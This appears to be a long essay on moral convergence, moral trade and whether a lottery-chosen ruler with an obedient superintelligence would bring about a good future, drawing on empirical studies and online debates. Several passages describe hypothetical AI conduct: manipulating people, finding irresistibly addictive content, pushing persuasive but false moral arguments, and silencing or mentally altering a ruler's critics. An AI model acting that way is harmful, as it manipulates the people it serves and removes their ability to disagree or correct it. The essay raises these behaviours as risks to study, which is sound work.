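The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing draws them together. If they were all climbing the same mountain, even those who started on opposite sides would get closer as they climbed. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes how very similar values might end up far apart because small differences grow, and how very different values might end up close together because they turn out to concern different aspects of the same thing.

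One reason to expect some agreement is that many moral disagreements are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. A superintelligence could tell them who was right about the effects and point out mistakes in reasoning that they would recognise at once.

Many people who read drafts of Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and bringing it about. MacAskill says this surprised him, especially since some people with this view doubt that there are objective moral facts. Their confidence is some evidence for the view, because they have thought about the subject. But they presumably enjoy reflecting more than most dictators do, so they may overestimate how much a dictator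 would reflect.

Experiments called *deliberative polls* somewhat support the hope that discussion narrows disagreement. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters, chosen to represent the country, to Texas for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefings, talked in small groups with moderators and questioned experts. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. A comparison group that didn't attend changed much less.

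Discussion can also make people's views more extreme, depending on who takes part. In 2005 Cass Sunstein, Reid Hastie and David Schkade gathered about 60 people from two cities in Colorado, one liberal and one conservative, and had them discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions with others from their own city. Most groups became more extreme, and the two cities ended up further apart. Fishkin's organisers chose the mix of people and the reading, but a ruler would choose both for himself and could choose flatterers.

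Philosophers have reflected on moral theory for much longer than a weekend, and they still disagree about it. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 32% of philosophers favoured deontology (which centres on duties and rules), 31% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 37% virtue ethics (which centres on character). They agreed much more about whether they would enter a machine that would give them any experiences they liked. About 77% said they would not, and 13% said they would. This agreement is mildly encouraging for Ben, although we don't know how many of them felt the same way before they studied philosophy.

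### A dilemma about moral truth

Forethought's main argument against convergence applies whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, there are objective moral facts that people could discover by reflecting. But Forethought expects most people to find these facts strange, even alien, and doubts that they would act on them.

Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong automatically gives someone a motive to avoid it. If it does, people have a reason not to find out which acts are wrong, much as they may avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. If it doesn't, everyone could learn which acts are wrong and carry on as before, like people who accept that they ought to give and still don't.

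Suppose instead that realism is false, and that what is good depends on what each person would want on reflection. People would then find it easier to care about the answer, because it would come from their own wishes, but nothing would make their answers match. Even after reflection, they could disagree about what makes a life go well, how to trade one good against another, and how to weigh a simple theory against a strong intuition. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experience is best.

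This argument is strong if the aim is a near-best future and that target is as narrow as Forethought believes, but much weaker if the aim is an acceptable future. People can disagree about the best possible experience and still agree that nobody should live in misery, and ordinary human sympathies might be enough for that.

The dilemma is also a problem for anyone who expects humans to converge but AIs to diverge. Forethought thinks shared human preferences are too imprecise to lead everyone to the same narrow target. Something else would have to lead people there, such as much better arguments for the correct view, and those arguments might also persuade aliens and AIs. So if reflection would lead a human dictator to a near-best future, it might lead an AI with alien values there too.

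### Which reflection counts

What someone would want on reflection may depend on how they reflect. Carlsmith asks us to imagine a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on him. He now thinks the novel would brainwash him, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him the truth. Someone who wants to know the altruist's true values has to decide whether his idealized self has read the novel.

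Even if the idealized self knew everything, the order in which he learned things might still affect what he came to want, and his mind would hardly be recognisable as that of the original person. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, and can't explain why to the present Carlsmith, who would prefer a world of puppies playing in the grass. He can't tell whether this other self has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

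One could also let people choose how they reflect. Fred's case works this way, because he already wished to be less hateful. But people are often unsure what sort of person they want to become, and some would choose a method that protected their errors. Appealing to what a person would choose *after* reflecting is circular, since someone who has been thoroughly brainwashed may well approve of the brainwashing.

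These difficulties don't make every answer arbitrary. Carlsmith notes that different methods may give many of the same answers, and that few versions of him would want to fill the universe with helium. This overlap could be enough to rule out some terrible futures, but it helps less in choosing between two futures that a person might come to love, such as Ann's and Ben's.

Dai has the more practical worry that human values may stop working properly under unfamiliar conditions. Image-recognition systems can make absurd mistakes when a picture differs from those they learned from, and Dai expects human moral judgement to have similar weaknesses. An AI that sincerely tried to find what someone most wanted might search until it found something they couldn't resist, far more addictive than video games. It might also come up with a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

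One argument for optimism is that people can step back and reason, and that human reasoning has coped well with environments very unlike the one it evolved in. Dai accepts that this offers some protection but doubts it would withstand much stronger pressure, since people already fall for cults and conspiracy theories. An AI may also learn to manipulate people more easily than it learns to help them think. Its trainers can easily check whether someone has changed their mind, but nobody has a good test for whether the reasons were good.

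Dai also fears that AIs will be worse at philosophy than at subjects where they can quickly learn whether they were right. If every argument has three possible replies, the tenth round of replies contains 59,049 arguments. Somebody has to decide which to follow up, and people already reach different conclusions after reading the same arguments. An adviser that picked the arguments could greatly influence the outcome, and different people's AIs might give them different answers.

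### Acting on the answer

A ruler who has reflected well, or has had an AI work out what he would think if he did, might still ignore the result. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. Most people would buy the present even if they suspected that, after countless years of ethical thought, they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests above a stranger's and would spend the money differently.

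Forethought suspects that most people would find the idea of an idealized self confusing, assume it would agree with them, or see it as alien and undesirable. The idealized self could try to explain its reasons, but an argument that takes a million years to appreciate may not persuade people who have only an afternoon to consider it. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

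Refusing the advice of one's idealized self isn't always a mistake. If a ruler's idealized self told him to replace humanity with patterns of light, the rest of us would be glad if he refused. But the same stubbornness would also lead him to keep his grudges when his idealized self advised him to give them up.

Professional ethicists are the closest thing we have to people who have reflected at length about ethics. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared them with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They found that ethicists behaved no better overall in matters such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers and answering students' emails. About 60% of the ethicists thought that regularly eating beef or pork was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of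 the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, a share not clearly different from that of the other groups.

When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, they also found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. Meat was the exception, since the ethicists disapproved of it more and reported eating less of it. Neither study can show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had gone into another field.

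An experiment with students avoids that problem. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and joined a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

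So moral argument can change what people do as well as what they say, even when nobody is obviously watching. But the change was modest. The students had also read a case for one conclusion rather than being left to reach their own, and the same method might have worked for a worse conclusion.

None of these studies comes close to testing centuries of assisted thought. A thousand years is nearly nine million hours, and the students had less than one hour of discussion. An ethicist's career is longer, but ethicists can't consult a superintelligence or edit their own motives, and they have to live among people who can criticise them. A ruler with all that help might do far better than an ethics professor, but he could also use it to make himself comfortable with whatever he was already doing.

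### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree may still be able to make a deal. *Moral trade* is an exchange in which at least one side is trying to make the world better by its own standards. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) gives the example of two groups competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering even if most wild habitats disappear.

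Each group scores its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0, so a 50% chance of winning gives each an expected score of 50. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species, and much less about termites. The two groups could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. They could also keep some of every species, and provide part of the spectacle with lifelike robots that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that each group would score this deal at 60, so both would prefer it to fighting.

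The terms depend on how likely each side is to win. The first row of this table uses Tomasik's numbers, and the other rows extend the example with invented numbers.

| Ecologists' chance of winning | Expected scores without a deal (ecologists, welfarists) | Scores with a deal (ecologists, welfarists) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50, 50 | 60, 60 |
| 90% | 90, 10 | 95, 30 |
| 100% | 100, 0 | No deal |

In the second row, the ecologists give up only some insects that no larger animal needs. They lose 5 points and the welfarists gain 30. Even a weak group can therefore get something it cares about if the strong group hardly minds giving it up. In the last row, the ecologists would still lose only 5 points by making the same concession, but they have no reason to make it because they are certain to win. A sole ruler is in the same position, so he might make the concession out of kindness, but nobody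 could get it from him by bargaining.

Forethought considers trade the most likely way to reach a near-best future. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent AIs could find such deals and help enforce them, so people would no longer have to trust one another. Partly because of considerations like these, MacAskill raised his estimate of how much of its possible value a surviving humanity will achieve, from under 1% to between 5% and 10%. He says in Forethought's summary that the estimate sets aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale.

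Deals are harder when both sides want as much of everything as they can get. Someone who values two galaxies exactly twice as much as one gains nothing by swapping a 50% chance of the whole universe for a guaranteed half. Tomasik imagines someone who would lose by the swap because they think the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To them, a brain made from half the universe's matter would be worth only a quarter as much as the largest possible one, while a 50% chance of the largest one is worth half as much as having it for certain.

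Similar values don't always make it easier for two groups to bargain, either. Forethought gives the example of two believers who both care about worship but serve different gods. Each may find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist than with the other, because no act of worship can serve both gods. Ann and Ben don't have this problem, since a life can contain both happiness and understanding.

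The timing of a bargain matters too. People whose ordinary wants are still unmet might settle for a comfortable life and leave the galaxies to others. Once they are rich enough to satisfy those wants, they may want galaxies as well.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can commit to mistreating vast numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Unlike the people in Cederborg's example, Alice doesn't have to want others to suffer. She only has to know that Bob would hate to see the animals mistreated. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

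Threats tend to put the kindest people at a disadvantage, because they care about more things that others could harm and are less willing to make threats themselves. The technology that makes promises reliable could also make threats more credible. On views that give suffering extra weight, carrying out threats could ruin the future even if it used only a small share of the universe's resources. A law against threats would help, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last.

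A sole ruler would be safe from all this, because nobody else could carry out a threat against him. His subjects would have nothing to offer him and no way to refuse his terms.

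## A future ruled by one ordinary person with a superintelligence

Suppose a lottery picks one adult from everyone alive and gives her an obedient superintelligence, a body that doesn't age, and complete protection from coups and assassins. Because she doesn't have to fight for power, she isn't selected for ruthlessness, as people worry real dictators are. But she also escapes the laws, voters and neighbours that have limited everyone who ever held power.

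Suppose the person with the superintelligence is Nora, who is 41 and manages a furniture shop. She loves her two sons, gives a little to charity and eats chicken most days. She has never hurt anyone for fun, but she hasn't forgiven a business partner who cheated her. Many other people who could end up with this power would differ from her in ways that matter. For example, about three-quarters of the world's people belong to a religion, and some of them would want everyone else to join theirs.

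### The first years

Optimists expect the reign to begin well. Nora could ask for an end to malaria, hunger and war without giving anything up. The blogger tetraspace argues in *Alignment to Evil* (2026) that an authoritarian with a superintelligence would create a world that falls short of utopia and might be a dystopia. A commenter replied that even a tiny interest in other people's well-being could produce a huge amount of it. A ruler who wanted worshippers could have them, and they could still have most of what they wanted.

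Another commenter answered that a tiny interest in other people's suffering could also produce a huge amount of suffering. Nora's grudge is against one man, so at first she is probably a danger to him and few others. Sceptics worry more about what she will be like after ten years of getting her way.

### Whether power would change her

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave Swiss business students real power over other people's money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In their first experiment, each of 162 leaders decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with followers in the same room. The leader could accept a default split, give up a little to help the followers, or take extra. For every 5 points a leader gained by taking extra, the followers lost 6 between them. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that let them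 take three times as much.

| Followers | Options | Estimated chance that the leader took extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% |

In the second experiment, everyone first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% said the leader should take extra. The researchers announced this result, then had 168 leaders make fifteen decisions each. Partway through, they gave some leaders two more followers, and later the larger option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking extra, 47% of those with little power never took extra in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at the start, but gaining power affected them as much as it affected the others.

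These results don't show that power changed anyone's character. When a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost 20 points instead of 60, so the harm may simply have looked smaller. The fourth option was also much more tempting. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of taking extra in all five rounds of a stage rose only from 20% to 25% when the new followers arrived, but then rose to 39% when the larger option was added. Neither explanation is very reassuring about Nora, since a ruler can spread the harm from a decision over eight billion people. But unlike the students, she could get more without taking it from someone else.

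Other evidence suggests that power makes some people less selfish. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of working adults and an experiment with students. Both measured *moral identity*, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. Some students wrote about a time when they had power, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. The survey showed a similar pattern.

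On this account, power frees people to act on what they already care about. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a research review, concludes that the effects of power aren't always predictably negative. *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* adds that powerful people who identify strongly with their group feel more responsible for it than the powerless do, though they may not act on the feeling. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links having little power to more self-promotional lying.

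Only a weak experiment supports the hope that a strong moral identity would protect Nora from the effects of power. Bendahan and colleagues point out that studies of this kind usually ask people to imagine or remember power, use low stakes, and risk letting participants guess what the researcher expects. In their own experiment, which used real power and real money, honesty did not protect participants, although honesty and moral identity are different traits.

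Some of the best-known evidence that power corrupts has also turned out to be weak. In 2016 Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated an experiment at about twenty universities and failed to confirm that recalling a time when they had power makes people worse at taking someone else's perspective. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards became so abusive that the researchers ended it after six days. Thibault Le Texier searched the archives and reported in 2019 that the researchers had coached the guards on how to make the prison harsh.

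So the experiments give some reason to expect Nora to take more than she now thinks is fair. They provide little evidence about whether she would become cruel, and they can't test the effects of power that nobody can take back, because no experimenter can grant it.

### Her opponents

Sooner or later, somebody will tell Nora that she has no right to rule. Optimists think she could safely ignore this, which few past rulers could do. Manuel Eisner, the criminologist who collected the medieval homicide rates, also studied 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800. About 15% were murdered, or roughly 1,000 murders per 100,000 years of rule. That is more than sixty times the rate among ordinary Londoners in the thirteenth century. A king in that much danger had reason to strike first, but Nora would not.

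But danger also gave rulers a reason to govern well. In a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, an autocrat delivers economic growth while the elite around him can remove him, and stops once he has made himself too secure to remove. Nora would lack that motive too, and we can't learn from history which missing motive would matter more, because every ruler on record had something to fear.

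Sceptics also point out that Nora could feel insulted without feeling threatened. She would probably be too squeamish to have a critic beaten, but that wouldn't stop her from using gentler methods. The superintelligence could talk him round, keep his speeches from reaching anyone, or adjust his brain so that he felt less angry. An ordinary person might approve the brain adjustment as a kindness, especially if the critic thanked her afterwards.

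### Lee Kuan Yew

Optimists who want a real example often choose Lee Kuan Yew, as Steven Byrnes's imaginary optimist did. Lee led Singapore from 1959 to 1990, as the country went from poor to rich, and he didn't loot it.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to work out how much credit individual leaders deserve for growth. They allowed for growth elsewhere in the region and under other leaders of the same country, then shrank each estimate to allow for luck. For 93% of about 650 leaders, they couldn't distinguish the leader's contribution from zero. Lee was one of the exceptions. He ranked eleventh, with an estimated contribution of 2.1 percentage points a year. Over thirty years that would make a country about 1.9 times as rich as it would otherwise have been:

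e^(0.0211 × 30) ≈ 1.9

The margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 3.5 points, so the true multiple could be as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.9. Lee still passes this test. But Seretse Khama, whom voters in Botswana repeatedly re-elected, ranked first, and three of the top five were prime ministers of democratic Japan, so good leadership doesn't require the freedom from checks that Nora would have.

Lee's treatment of opponents looks less impressive. His government arrested Chia Thye Poh, a former opposition member of parliament, in 1966 and held him for more than twenty years without a trial. The government lifted the last restrictions on him only in 1998.

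Lee also made a mistake that voters corrected. He worried that educated women were having too few children, and in 1984 his government gave the children of some graduate mothers priority for school places. It also offered poor, less educated mothers money to be sterilised after one or two children. In that December's election, his party's vote share fell by about 13 points. The government soon dropped the school scheme, but an absolute ruler with the same convictions could have kept such policies for centuries.

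Lee was also unusual. In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) looked at 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 and counted the autocrats under whom growth was significantly better or worse than average.

| | Share of 661 autocrats | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better growth | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Significantly worse growth | 6.8% | 2.5% |

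The first share is too close to 2.5% to rule out chance, while the second is clearly higher. Rizio and Skali also found that growth fell when the bad autocrats took power but didn't reliably rise when the good ones did, and concluded that the good ones mostly benefited from growth that was already under way. This is less convincing, because they had selected the bad autocrats for low growth, which makes a fall on their arrival likely, and their estimates for the good ones were positive but very uncertain.

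For economic growth, the lack of checks on a ruler seems to matter more than the lack of elections. *Personalist penalty*, a UChicago Harris study of 179 countries from 1960 to 2010, found that autocracies in which parties, legislatures or armies constrain the ruler grew about as fast as democracies. The slow growth was concentrated in one-man regimes, and Nora would face fewer checks than any ruler in history.

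Still, growth figures are only an indirect test of how she would rule. Unlike her, most of these men had to fight for their position, and they had no superintelligence to run their economies. A country can also grow quickly while its ruler treats people badly. Rizio and Skali can't tell a kind autocrat from a selfish one who finds growth useful, so even the small share of successes may overstate how many meant well.

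### Her advisers

Papaioannou and van Zanden argue that dictators find it harder to follow sound policies the longer they stay in office, because people stop telling them the truth and repeated success changes their personality (the *winner effect*).

A superintelligence could solve the first problem. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao Zedong could cause a famine without wanting one. A machine that had nothing to fear from Nora could count the grain and tell her the result.

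But Nora would decide how often the superintelligence told her such things, and in what tone. After a bad week she might ask it to stop bringing up chickens. Criticism could fade without her forbidding it or even disliking it very much, because each request for a little less would seem reasonable and nobody else could reverse it.

She would also have human advisers, such as her sons and her oldest friends. They knew her before the lottery, so they might be franker than courtiers. But they would depend on her for their homes, their safety and perhaps their next thousand years of life, which would make it hard to tell her she was being a bully. Even honest advice might not prevent the winner effect, since her plans really would keep succeeding.

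### Her own mind

Commenters on *Alignment to Evil* argued about whether a permanent ruler would come to care about more beings or fewer. One thought that anyone with more empathy than sadism would tend to grow more generous over lifetimes of absolute power, but admitted that the argument wasn't solid.

The first sceptic answered that people don't average their empathy and sadism. They can feel great empathy for those inside their moral circle while enjoying the suffering of those outside it, so the outcome depends on where they draw the line. The sceptic thought three things move the line: abstract argument, social pressure, and whether the outsiders seem hostile. A ruler controls the social pressure, and many people hate an authoritarian, so only argument is left to widen the circle. The sceptic added that in practice, power almost always seems to make people worse. The optimist replied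 that knowledge enlightens people, while fear and resentment hold them back, and that no human has ever been as secure as this ruler would be.

A second sceptic doubted that the ruler's mind would stay human for long. She might merge with the superintelligence, and she might lose the human quirk of letting outside arguments change her values. Her circle of moral concern could also shrink as years of treating people like dolls made her callous, or it might grow only after there was nobody left to benefit. The optimist replied that changes drastic enough to stop the circle from widening might also stop it from shrinking. The sceptic agreed, but expected the process to be chaotic and unlikely to lead to an acceptable outcome.

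The two came closer to agreeing when they discussed fairly good but imperfect people instead of tyrants. The optimist expected such people to protect themselves from changes that would horrify them today. The sceptic accepted that things would probably turn out fine if such a ruler gave human flourishing a high priority, kept control of the AI, and didn't edit herself into insanity.

This concession is important, but it may only partly apply to Nora, because her sons come first and strangers perhaps third or fourth. The optimist thought that a ruler with several priorities might satisfy them all and so preserve a good deal of human flourishing. That seems plausible for Nora, since looking after strangers wouldn't take anything from her sons.

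However, her safeguards against becoming worse by her present standards could also stop her from becoming better by standards she doesn't yet hold. If she fixed her values in the first year, she would keep her indifference to chickens along with her love for her sons. She might lose both if she left her values open to change.

### The galaxies

At some point the superintelligence will ask Nora what to do with the rest of the universe. Optimists expect her to say something like "fill it with happy families". Sceptics think she might never answer, or might ask for wild planets because she likes nature programmes. Most people have never had a preference about distant galaxies, so her first answer could matter enormously.

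We can use some invented numbers to see when her rule would be better than an empty universe. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a pleasant future worth 0.1, where a near-best future is worth 1. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a horrific future, which is *k* times as bad as a near-best future is good, and a 9% chance of a future worth nothing. The expected value is:

0.90 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0 − 0.01 × *k* = 0.09 − 0.01*k*

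This is positive only if *k* is less than 9. If a horrific future were as intense and as large as a near-best one, MacAskill's weight of roughly four to ten for suffering could give either answer. The result also changes a great deal with the numbers we put in:

| Value of the pleasant future (90% chance) | Chance of horror | Nora's rule beats an empty universe if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 90 |
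| 0.1 | 1% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 45 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.009 |

The last row uses the score that MacAskill and Moorhouse give common-sense utopia on a view with no upper limit on value. If Nora's kindness affected only the area near Earth but a horror would spread across the galaxies, even a small risk of horror would outweigh almost any amount of comfort on Earth. If the effects of her grudges were also limited to that area, the worst case would be less bad, and the sum could become positive again.

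An ordinary person could cause horrific suffering without being a sadist, for example by deciding that her religion requires a hell or by letting wild animals suffer on a billion planets. Nobody knows whether 1% is a fair estimate of how likely this is.

A positive result only means that Nora's rule is better than nothing. Suppose sharing power among many people gave a 70% chance of a future worth 0.3, and otherwise one worth nothing. The expected value of sharing power would be 0.21, more than twice what Nora's rule could offer even with no risk of horror.

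### Why people who accept the claim might still oppose her

Someone could expect Nora's future to be pleasant and still think that nobody should have her power. Eight billion people would live under her without having agreed to it. A lottery is at least fairer than a coup, and ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot. But Athenian officials usually served for one year and had to account for their conduct when they left.

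The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people aren't free if someone else could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, everyone would lose their freedom on the day of the lottery, before Nora had given any orders. Many parents of sick children would gladly accept that in return for a cure, and a future can be acceptable in this report's sense without being free. But if Nora were the only person who could offer the cure, their agreement wouldn't give her much legitimacy.

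Losing the ability to correct mistakes is a practical objection as well as a moral one. If the lottery had taken place in 1700, the winner would probably have thought it natural for husbands to rule their wives, and might have thought the same about slavery. We have no reason to think people today have got everything right. Voters make terrible mistakes too. In the 1980s, a majority in many countries might have voted to "cure" gay people by rewriting their minds. But public opinion in those countries later changed, partly because gay people could argue back and new generations grew up.

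Nora could restore some of this by giving up her power. She could ask the superintelligence to help design a system in which nobody, including herself, could rule alone. She would have to do this fairly soon, before she got used to winning, but an ordinary person who had never wanted to rule might well do it. That may be the best outcome anyone could hope for from the lottery.

In reality, the ruler won't be chosen by lottery. tetraspace expects that authoritarians who understand what superintelligence can do will use their armies and police to take control of whoever is building it. If people came to believe that almost any human ruler would be good enough, they might resist less, and ambitious people could tell themselves that seizing power would do no harm.

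Habryka draws the opposite lesson in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. He thinks it isn't worth racing recklessly to beat a rival whose victory would be tolerable. But he also wants many people's values to shape the future, partly so that nobody has an incentive to endanger humanity in order to become a god. He suggests threatening to destroy the prize if a reckless racer wins it. The threat is hard to believe, though, because carrying it out would destroy a future he expects to be far better than nothing.
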